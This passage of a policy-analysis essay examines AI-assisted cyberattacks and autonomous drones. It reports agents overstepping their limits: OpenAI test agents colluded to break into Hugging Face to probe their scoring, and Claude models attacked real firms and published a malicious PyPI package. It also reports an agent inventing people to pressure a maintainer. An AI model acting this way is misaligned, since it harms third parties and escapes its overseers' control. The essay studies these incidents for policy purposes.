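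The success rate of four out of five mostly reflects who reports. The victims came forward voluntarily within a few days, and an organisation is far more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt. If agents had attacked a thousand Swiss companies, broken into four and been noticed failing at only one other, the agency would have received the same five reports.

The Swiss agency and its counterparts abroad do not sell security products, which makes them a useful check on the companies that do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September 2026, some of which caused downtime. The Italian response team directly observed autonomous agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. The FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, a free program for testing security with AI agents. According to Markovic, attackers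 had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other fields.

Security companies, all of which profit from worried customers, have published more detail. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, has tracked several campaigns. Its *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes attackers who used autonomous agents with standard hacking tools to break into several kinds of system. Its *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes spies who attacked government servers with their own software. Other companies report how much one person can now attempt. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator who ran 66 operations in sixteen days and reached 48 systems.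 Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes another who used a system of twelve agents against organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 says people still set the targets, which seems to conflict with Google's account of exploit_agent. But Anthropic mainly sees attackers who use its own models, so its records would not include hackers who rely on local models, whose attacks may be the least supervised.

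The rest of the evidence has a similar problem, since it comes from careless hackers. Researchers learned about exploit_agent and VULONE's operator because both had left a server exposed, and nobody knows whether careful hackers are further ahead.

### The count of unknown flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that hackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it or has a fix. According to Otto, Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, and 22 that August. These counts alone don't establish whether AI caused the increase.

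Chance is an unlikely explanation. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, the probability of 22 or more in a given month would be about 0.2%. But zero-days are not independent. The attackers who exploited PaperCut in late August combined two, so one discovery may have added two to the count.

The figures also depend on what defenders detect. If more defenders are searching, or searching with AI, the count rises even if hackers' behavior doesn't change. Markovic reports that disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled in number between January and August, which could mean that everyone, including researchers, was finding more. AI may well be the reason, but that would not show that AI was carrying out the attacks.

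The zero-day count would not include exploit_agent's attacks, however many websites it broke into, because exploit_agent starts from a published patch and the flaws it attacks are no longer zero-days.

Traces in the exploits are better evidence. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. The script could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool if the intruder already had a valid password. Google thinks it may have prevented a mass attack by finding the flaw first. The script was full of textbook explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Counting how many of August's 22 exploits had such traces would be much more informative than the total, although a careful hacker could delete them.

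### Failed exploits, noisy traces and patching

Many of the exploits that AI writes do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, patched two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did nothing and were probably AI-generated. But at least one attack succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that intruders used the flaws to get at password data in a European government body, and that there were signs they were using AI agents.

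The most precise figures come from Cisco's security researchers, who examined the exposed server of a group they call UAT-10147. The group's AI-built tools had scanned more than 650,000 systems, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, according to ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success*. The successful break-ins used old flaws that already had patches. One exploit succeeded on 24 of 13,028 machines, or about one in 540. As with GTG-1002, attackers can tolerate a low success rate when each attempt takes few resources.

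Google says that current agent tools also "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This helps organisations that have someone monitoring their networks, but many small companies and schools do not. It also helps less when intruders can take over a network in minutes. Google expects later versions to be harder to detect.

Patching is the strongest of these limits, because even a skilled, quiet and unsupervised attacker cannot enter a site through a flaw the site has fixed. But exploit_agent can use the patch to find the flaw, so each site now has to install the patch before exploit_agent attacks. In the formula above, shortening *h* from seven days to one would cut the share of sites still vulnerable after a day from 91% to 50%. Automatic updates could reduce it further.

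### Task, control, harm and spread

exploit_agent has one fixed job, so it is closer to a narrow system than Claude Code was in GTG-1002's hands. The models inside it are general, however, and its operator could give them other work. On the task limit, nobody has reported that it did anything its operator did not want. (Agents that AI companies were testing in 2026 did enter real systems against their developers' wishes, as the next section describes.)

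The operator could presumably stop exploit_agent by shutting down the server. But without an approval point, this is the only kind of control left, and it comes too late for any site the system has already entered. No AI company could have stopped the local models, and the victims could only defend themselves.

The harm is the hardest to judge. Google has not published the number of victims of exploit_agent, so that case hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses. A limit seems to have disappeared there, and a victim count could help show whether the damage grew as a result. The PaperCut campaign and the six-hour theft are more useful. In both, AI removed much of the labour that used to limit how many organisations a few people could attack, and the victims or stolen credentials numbered in the hundreds or thousands. That favours the other-limits hypothesis, but only modestly, because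 hackers carried out mass attacks before they had AI.

The Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools freely available online nearly doubled between October and late November. Several tools that attackers use, including ARTEX and PentAGI, are open-source programs for penetration testing, the legitimate work that the GTG-1002 hackers claimed to be doing. The maker of such a program could truthfully tell a regulator that the program's scope is fixed and limited to finding and exploiting flaws, which is roughly what the maker would have to show to qualify for Aguirre's proposed safe harbor for narrow systems.

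## AI agents that left their tests and entered real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing how well their models could hack. The hackers behind exploit_agent and the Claude campaign of 2025 meant to break into other people's systems, but these agents were supposed to attack only practice targets.

Developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they usually run them without the filters that block hacking in the public version. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove it got in.

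### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to get its flag by using one specified flaw in a piece of software. The instructions said any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone.

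The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

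OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were trying to get the test answers. According to METR, however, agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the flags but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

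Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

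The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One stopped because nobody had asked for an attack on a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board joined in. METR had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR warns that the model, which had taken part in the attack, may have described the agents too charitably.

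Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and took several credentials, but did not report any tampering with public models. Five of the datasets belonged to customers. OpenAI adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.

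Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut the agents off on 13 July, after about two and a half days. It still did not know whose agents they were when it announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, by which time agents had also taken over part of its research infrastructure, and the company connected them to the Hugging Face break-in a day later. OpenAI could have known much sooner, because an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

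OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including deceiving the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance.

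The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the number is right, the Hugging Face incident was the worst known case of a fairly common problem.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had similar incidents, but none has reported one on the scale of 700 agents attacking one company.

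The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants any profits from OpenAI's practices and court orders to change them. Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand. Under the strict liability Aguirre proposes, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving what OpenAI knew.

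### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

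In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted some records. The model wrote at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. The model had needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and had looked for money to pay for the phone number it needed to get that address. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be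 "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. The fourth and earliest incident occurred in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

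The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. PyPI's security system removed the package automatically. Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April, so it had missed them for up to three months. It missed the January incident for about seven months.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view had some merit, since Anthropic had misinformed the models about where they were. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

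By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned, largely because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model usually kept attacking when restarted, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done.

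Anthropic separately counts a case, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

### Similar cases at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, which cites The Information. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. It is unclear who noticed the break-in, or when.

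In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies, also during a test by Irregular with a fictional target, and stopped when it determined that they were real. Google learned of this at the end of July but felt no need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said they caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment. Anthropic had said something similar in July, before it ran its experiments.

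The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents are not independent evidence, because one testing company's mistakes contributed to all of them.

### Whether the models' generality caused the overreach

All these agents had narrow assignments. In its first statement, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". But the models were general, and that may be why they entered real systems.

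The best evidence for this is OpenAI's explanation of the message board. The company had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and it believes they generalised this to tests in which they were supposed to work alone. Mythos 5's search for a phone number also drew on abilities that have little to do with hacking, whereas a network scanner that can't find its target reports a failure and stops. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise emphasises the models' abilities, relaying AI safety experts' view that the break-in showed OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On this reading, the incidents support Aguirre and Yampolskiy, although both write about AI in general rather than these tests.

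But narrow systems cheat too. OpenAI mentions a program that was trained on a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Like the ExploitGym agents, it pursued the score at the expense of the task its developers intended. It could only steer a boat, so its cheating stayed inside the game. Generality probably didn't create the tendency to cheat, but it greatly extended what a cheating system could reach.

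Generality also can't explain why some general models overreach much more than others. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are no less general, did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Training, set-up and impossible tasks evidently also matter a great deal.

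### A narrow assignment and a narrow system

The other reading is that telling a system to do one job doesn't make it narrow. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos comes close to this view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He calls the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and writes that long-established security practices still determine how such cases turn out. If he is right, the barriers around an agent matter more than the wording of its task.

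Miotti's criterion is that a developer should be able to say before deployment what a system can and cannot do. Anthropic said its models could not reach the internet, but they could, which shows how difficult the criterion is to meet.

The 2025 espionage campaign suggested that an agent built on a general model is narrow if its developer fixes its instructions and tools. That test looks too easy to pass after the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI had fixed both, but the agents disregarded the instructions and found ways around the limits on their tools. A customer-service agent that can see only an order database may well be narrow. But an agency deciding whether it belongs in a safe harbor would need more than a list of its permitted tools. It would need to know whether the limit holds when the agent is stuck and looking for a workaround.

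The two readings are compatible, and both seem largely right. These incidents give some support to the claim that software that can do only one thing stays contained, because general models strayed from their tasks and the tracking software on Ukrainian drones has not been shown to. They give no support to the same claim about general models assigned a single job, and many of the products that companies will want to call narrow are such models.

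Even the evidence that truly narrow software stays contained is modest, because the conditions were very different. A drone's tracking software runs for a few seconds on a job it can usually do. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run with instructions to break into something, and many of OpenAI's agents had a task that nobody could have completed. A fairer comparison would be a small model trained only to write exploits, like the Cisco researchers' model, run in the same faulty tests. Such a model would be unlikely to organise hundreds of others or look for a phone number.

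In the tests where a fictional company shared its name with a real one, a simple hacking tool aimed at that name could also have attacked the real company, much as the drones at Rēzekne hit the wrong country's fuel depot. Gemini recognised the mistake and stopped, which the simple tool could not have done.

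## What limited the harm in these cases, and what the limits depended on

The properties in the table below are Aguirre's (autonomy, generality and intelligence), and the last four columns are the limits that make up containment.

| Case | Who chose the target | Strong properties | Task | Control | Harm | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | The pilot | Autonomy, probably intelligence | Held | Lost for the last seconds if jamming cut the link | Small per strike, but the total grew with numbers and range | Failed |
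| Drones that chose their own targets | Software, within an area or list that people set | Autonomy; intelligence unclear | Held, as far as anyone knows | None once the drones flew without a link | Three civilians dead in the one well-documented strike | Failed: the parts are on open sale |
| Stray long-range drones | People, as coordinates | Autonomy | Disputed | Usually none in flight | Two light injuries, partly by luck | Failed long ago |
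| Target-generation software in Gaza | Software proposed, officers approved | None, or intelligence | Held, though officers widened the task | Held | Failed | Mostly held |
| Espionage campaign through Claude | People | All three | Failed for Anthropic, held for the hackers | Held late, when Anthropic banned the accounts | A handful of confirmed break-ins | Failed within a year |
| exploit_agent | Software, among unpatched sites | Autonomy, probably intelligence; its models are general | Held, as far as anyone knows | Only by shutting down the server | Unknown | Failing: similar tools are free |
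| Agents that left their tests | The agents | All three | Failed | Held late, after days or months | Stolen credentials and data, some deleted records | Partly held: some models stayed unreleased |

If CSIS's hit rates are right, the tracking software on Ukrainian drones probably counts as intelligent, because it beats even highly skilled pilots over the last few hundred metres.

The task limit held best for the systems with the fewest strong properties, as Aguirre would expect. The harm limit did not follow this pattern. By far the most people died in Gaza, where the software may have had none of the three properties, while the agents with all three are not known to have killed anyone. The difference is mostly because people had connected the Gaza software to an air force and the agents only to the internet.

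### Range and explosive load

A drone's battery or fuel limits how far it can fly, and its warhead limits how much it can destroy. Neither limit comes from the software being narrow. The same tracking program would work on a drone with ten times the explosives, and a program that needs only a small computer leaves more weight for fuel and warhead.

Small warheads limit the damage, even in large numbers. Ten thousand Hornets with 4.5 kg warheads carry 45 tonnes in total, less than two B-52 bombers can carry in one flight.

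The limit on range is weakening quickly. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that drones on fibre-optic cable typically flew 15–25 km in January 2026 and that some have since reached 40–50 km. Ukraine's launches of long-range drones have grown even faster, from 110 in January 2024 to about 7,000 a month by March 2026. Neither increase required software with a wider scope, and a drone on a cable needs no AI.

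Cyberattacks lack the limits that a battery and a warhead place on a drone. exploit_agent can reach any website on the internet, and each further attack takes only a little computing time.

### Jamming, interception and patching

Narrow software is easier to fool than a person, and defenders exploit this. An autopilot cannot detect that its satellite signal is nonsensical, and recognition software may miss a truck with painted stripes. To this extent, countermeasures work because the systems are narrow. But a fooled drone still comes down somewhere, sometimes in another country, as happened in Latvia.

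Jamming stops many remotely piloted drones, but it has also pushed armies towards autonomy. Molloy reports that a 20-watt jammer could be effective in 2022 and 2023, whereas in 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel is often not worth using. As jammers improve, armies have more reason to buy drones that need no radio link, which nobody can call back.

Interception, by contrast, has improved. According to Molloy, Ukraine stopped 92% of Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026. An interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000 and a Geran-2 costs $35,000 to $45,000, so Ukraine can afford to keep shooting. At 92%, though, about 80 drones would still get through an attack the size of Russia's largest, which involved 999. Ukraine wants to reach 95%, which would cut the share getting through from 8% to 5%, but Russia could cancel that gain by launching 60% more drones.

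A safe harbor would apply mostly in peacetime, when nobody is shooting the machines down. If enemy fire kept the damage low in Ukraine, the record there makes narrow systems look better contained than they would be elsewhere. But the maker of a delivery drone is not trying to hurt anyone, so there would be much less damage to prevent.

Software patches limit hackers in a similar way, and they work equally well against narrow and general attackers. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, because AI will get better at writing secure software. He may well be right, but in the meantime exploit_agent attacks sites that patch late, and better new software doesn't protect a school that still runs the old version.

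### Approval points

Human approval is required because people set rules requiring it. A Hornet can attack by itself, but the Azov corps still requires an operator's decision. A narrow task can make that decision easier, since a pilot can often see at a glance whether the software has marked a tank. Lavender's task was also narrow, but no officer could tell in 20 seconds whether a man was a militant.

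Approval protects people only if the person who gives it cares about them. The Israeli officers and the hackers who used Claude all wanted their attacks to succeed. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst run, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people online to press the maintainer into accepting it. Unlike the officers and the hackers, the maintainer had good reason to say no, and refused the code.

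Armies are under pressure to give approval earlier and for more shots at once. Molloy recommends that Australia let its defences fire on large drone swarms without a human decision on each shot, as long as people have approved the mission's limits and target types beforehand. This makes sense against drones with nobody aboard, but a single approval would cover hundreds of shots, much as a single threshold in Lavender covered thousands of names.

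Technology can also keep people in charge. In March 2026 Ukrainian operators shot down Shahed drones with interceptors they flew remotely, and the defence minister said in April that this would work over hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. A soldier told Molloy that manufacturers were all working towards fully autonomous interceptors, "but they are not there yet".

### Monitoring by AI companies

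Monitoring is more likely to limit harm from general-purpose models than from narrow systems. The most capable general-purpose models need data centres, so most people use them through a company that can watch for abuse, as Anthropic did. Nobody monitors the computer in a self-targeting drone or a small exploit-writing model on a laptop. A safe harbor for narrow systems would therefore cover many systems that nobody monitors.

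The limit is weakening as models that anyone can download improve. Aguirre warns in Keep the Future Human that once a model is open, people can remove most of its safety measures and generally do. Companies can also miss what happens on their own computers. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

### The systems' own errors

Many errors do follow from narrowness. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier 2026) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher tried to train not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Drone software that mistakes a puddle for a vehicle likewise lacks the general knowledge needed to correct the error. But general models also make mistakes, as Claude did when it reported passwords that did not work.

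Errors are an unreliable protection. They may spare the intended target and kill somebody else, as in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone never reached the propane tanks. Developers also work harder to remove this limit than any other. Molloy's study calls AI terminal guidance "immature and unreliable at scale" and says it may mature within one to five years. That is hard to reconcile with the report that Ukraine used 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance, unless a large share missed. Either way, regulators cannot rely on this limit, because it disappears as the technology improves.

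### No runaway system after years of mass use

Even so, one could argue that the record supports the claim that narrow autonomy stays contained. Ukraine and Russia have used thousands of narrow autonomous weapons, and nobody has reported one that resisted being switched off, copied itself or switched to a different task. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, general-purpose agents attacked real targets in 8% of runs. If Hornets departed from their task that often, 10,000 of them would have produced about 800 cases, and somebody would probably have noticed.

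This argument has no prominent advocate. Aguirre and the podcast host Gus Docker come closest to making it, but neither cites the mass use of such systems in war.

The 8% figure is also a poor measure. It comes from a single exercise, whereas Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. A drone's tracking software cannot do another job, however long an army uses it. It has behaved well, but that is little evidence of how narrow systems with more options will behave.

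Supporters have a better argument, which is that most of the harm that did occur followed human intent. The hackers who used Claude wanted to steal data, and Israeli officers bombed houses knowing that families were inside. This is misuse. The strictest proposals are motivated by fear of losing control, and a machine that does what its owner wants is still under control, even when the owner wants something terrible.

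That is a sound reason not to count Gaza as a case of AI escaping its users, but Gaza still counts against the harm limit, which covers damage whether or not anybody intended it. Aguirre himself treats misuse as one of the main dangers of AI tools, because they could give a very broad range of people "high capability plus high loyalty". Today, he writes, somebody who wants a new chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to break the law. A perfectly obedient machine would remove the need for persuasion, so good control can make misuse worse.

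It is also hard to separate misuse from loss of control. Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, argues that people never state a goal completely, so a machine can do harm while pursuing the goal it was given. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian crew presumably wanted an explosion at the gas station and got one against a nearby wall, which could be classed as misuse, loss of control or an ordinary crash. Schneier also objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it takes responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies. His objection matters more for liability law than the choice of label, because liability law has to settle who pays.

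### Outside limits that people are removing

Another reading is that narrow systems did limited harm where something other than their narrowness held them back, and that armies and hackers are removing those restraints. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting". The International Committee of the Red Cross also holds that limits must come from outside the systems, as it states in the title of *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

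Most of the evidence on the five limits fits this reading. Only the errors and some of the ways to fool a drone result in large part from narrowness. Interception is an exception to the erosion of these limits, and defenders may yet win in cybersecurity.

Supporters of lighter rules can answer that external limits work better on narrow systems. A drone cannot persuade a soldier not to fire a shotgun at it, whereas the agent in the British exercise invented people to wear down a maintainer. If narrow systems never resist these limits, narrowness does help contain them, and ordinary rules about range, numbers and human approval may be enough to keep them safe.

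The strongest point in favour of the claim that narrow autonomy stays contained is that these systems do not work around their own limits. However, their owners can do it for them. Ukrainian and Russian engineers change frequencies to avoid jamming, extend range and retrain models to recognise decoys, often within weeks. A law that only requires the software's scope to be fixed would not cover any of these changes.

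### Systems too weak or too general to test the claim

These cases may also hardly test the claim. A proper test would need a narrow, highly capable system that can act alone for a long time. Terminal guidance acts alone for seconds, and Molloy considers it immature. The autopilots on long-range drones fly for hours but are not capable of much. Lavender does not act, and Claude is not narrow. Self-targeting drones come closest, but the public evidence on them is mainly one well-documented strike and a drone maker's story.

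This is largely right about highly capable systems. But the claim that narrow autonomous systems have so far stayed contained also covers weak systems, and many of those in use are weak. A safe harbor would cover them too. For example, the stray drones that reached a fuel depot at Rēzekne, in the wrong country, didn't need intelligence to get there.

An untested claim gives little support to the case for lighter treatment. Aguirre wants autonomous systems to carry guarantees that limit their scope of action. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The war has not produced such a guarantee, and the published hit rates do not show how often a guided drone hits the wrong people.

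### An update with invented numbers

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should move somebody. All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose that a person is 70% confident that narrowness itself bounds the harm, and then learns two things:

- Armies have used narrow autonomous weapons on a mass scale without a runaway system. The person considers this 95% likely if narrowness bounds the harm and 85% likely if it does not.
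- A self-targeting drone has killed bystanders. The person considers this 30% likely if narrowness bounds the harm and 60% likely if it does not.

The new odds are

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.95}{0.85} \times \frac{0.30}{0.60} \approx 1.30,$$

which is a probability of about 57%. Years of mass use raise the person's confidence only from 70% to 72%, because almost everybody expected no runaway. The drone strike then lowers it by 15 points.

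The result depends heavily on the last pair of numbers. One could argue that a bound on harm allows for three deaths, and that a drone without any AI could have crashed into the same wall. Someone convinced by this might put the deaths at 50% likely if narrowness bounds the harm and 60% likely if it does not. The probability is then about 68%, nearly where it started.

Which pair is more reasonable depends partly on how many of these drones have flown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one flight in 1,000 kills a bystander if narrowness bounds the harm and three in 1,000 do if it does not. The chance of at least one such flight among *n* is

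$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For 300 flights, that gives 26% and 59%, close to the first pair. For 3,000 flights, it gives 95% and almost 100%, so news that a drone has killed somebody would hardly change the odds. If Beskrestnov's estimate for the V2U is right, Russia could have made that many flights in two to three months, though it is unclear how many of those drones chose their own targets. The number of deaths per flight would be far more informative than the first death, but it isn't public.

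The starting point matters as well. A person who began at 50% would end at 36% with the first pair.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have mostly responded with talks. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

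The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back on the final night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the second phrase. A group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

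*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, while JURIST and Løvold also blame the United States, which preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war cover these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement".

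Even a strong treaty would cover few of the seven cases. JURIST cites a UN definition under which an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. This includes the self-targeting drones, but not a drone whose pilot has marked the target, an autopilot that flies to coordinates, or software that only makes proposals to officers. The convention also does not deal with hacking. The definition depends on what people let the machine decide, not on how narrow its software is, so a drone that can recognise only propane tanks would count if it attacked them without human intervention.

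Other talks on military AI have been broader but have not produced binding rules. Participants at a 2026 meeting in Geneva discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which could have covered Lavender, to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus (Arms Control Association, 2026). The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

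The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, and Just Security reports that Kenya will host the next one in April 2027. Russia was not invited to the earlier summits because of its invasion of Ukraine, but the countries that matter most are often reluctant to commit. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration, and quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz on the "growing gap" between the talks and what armies are doing.
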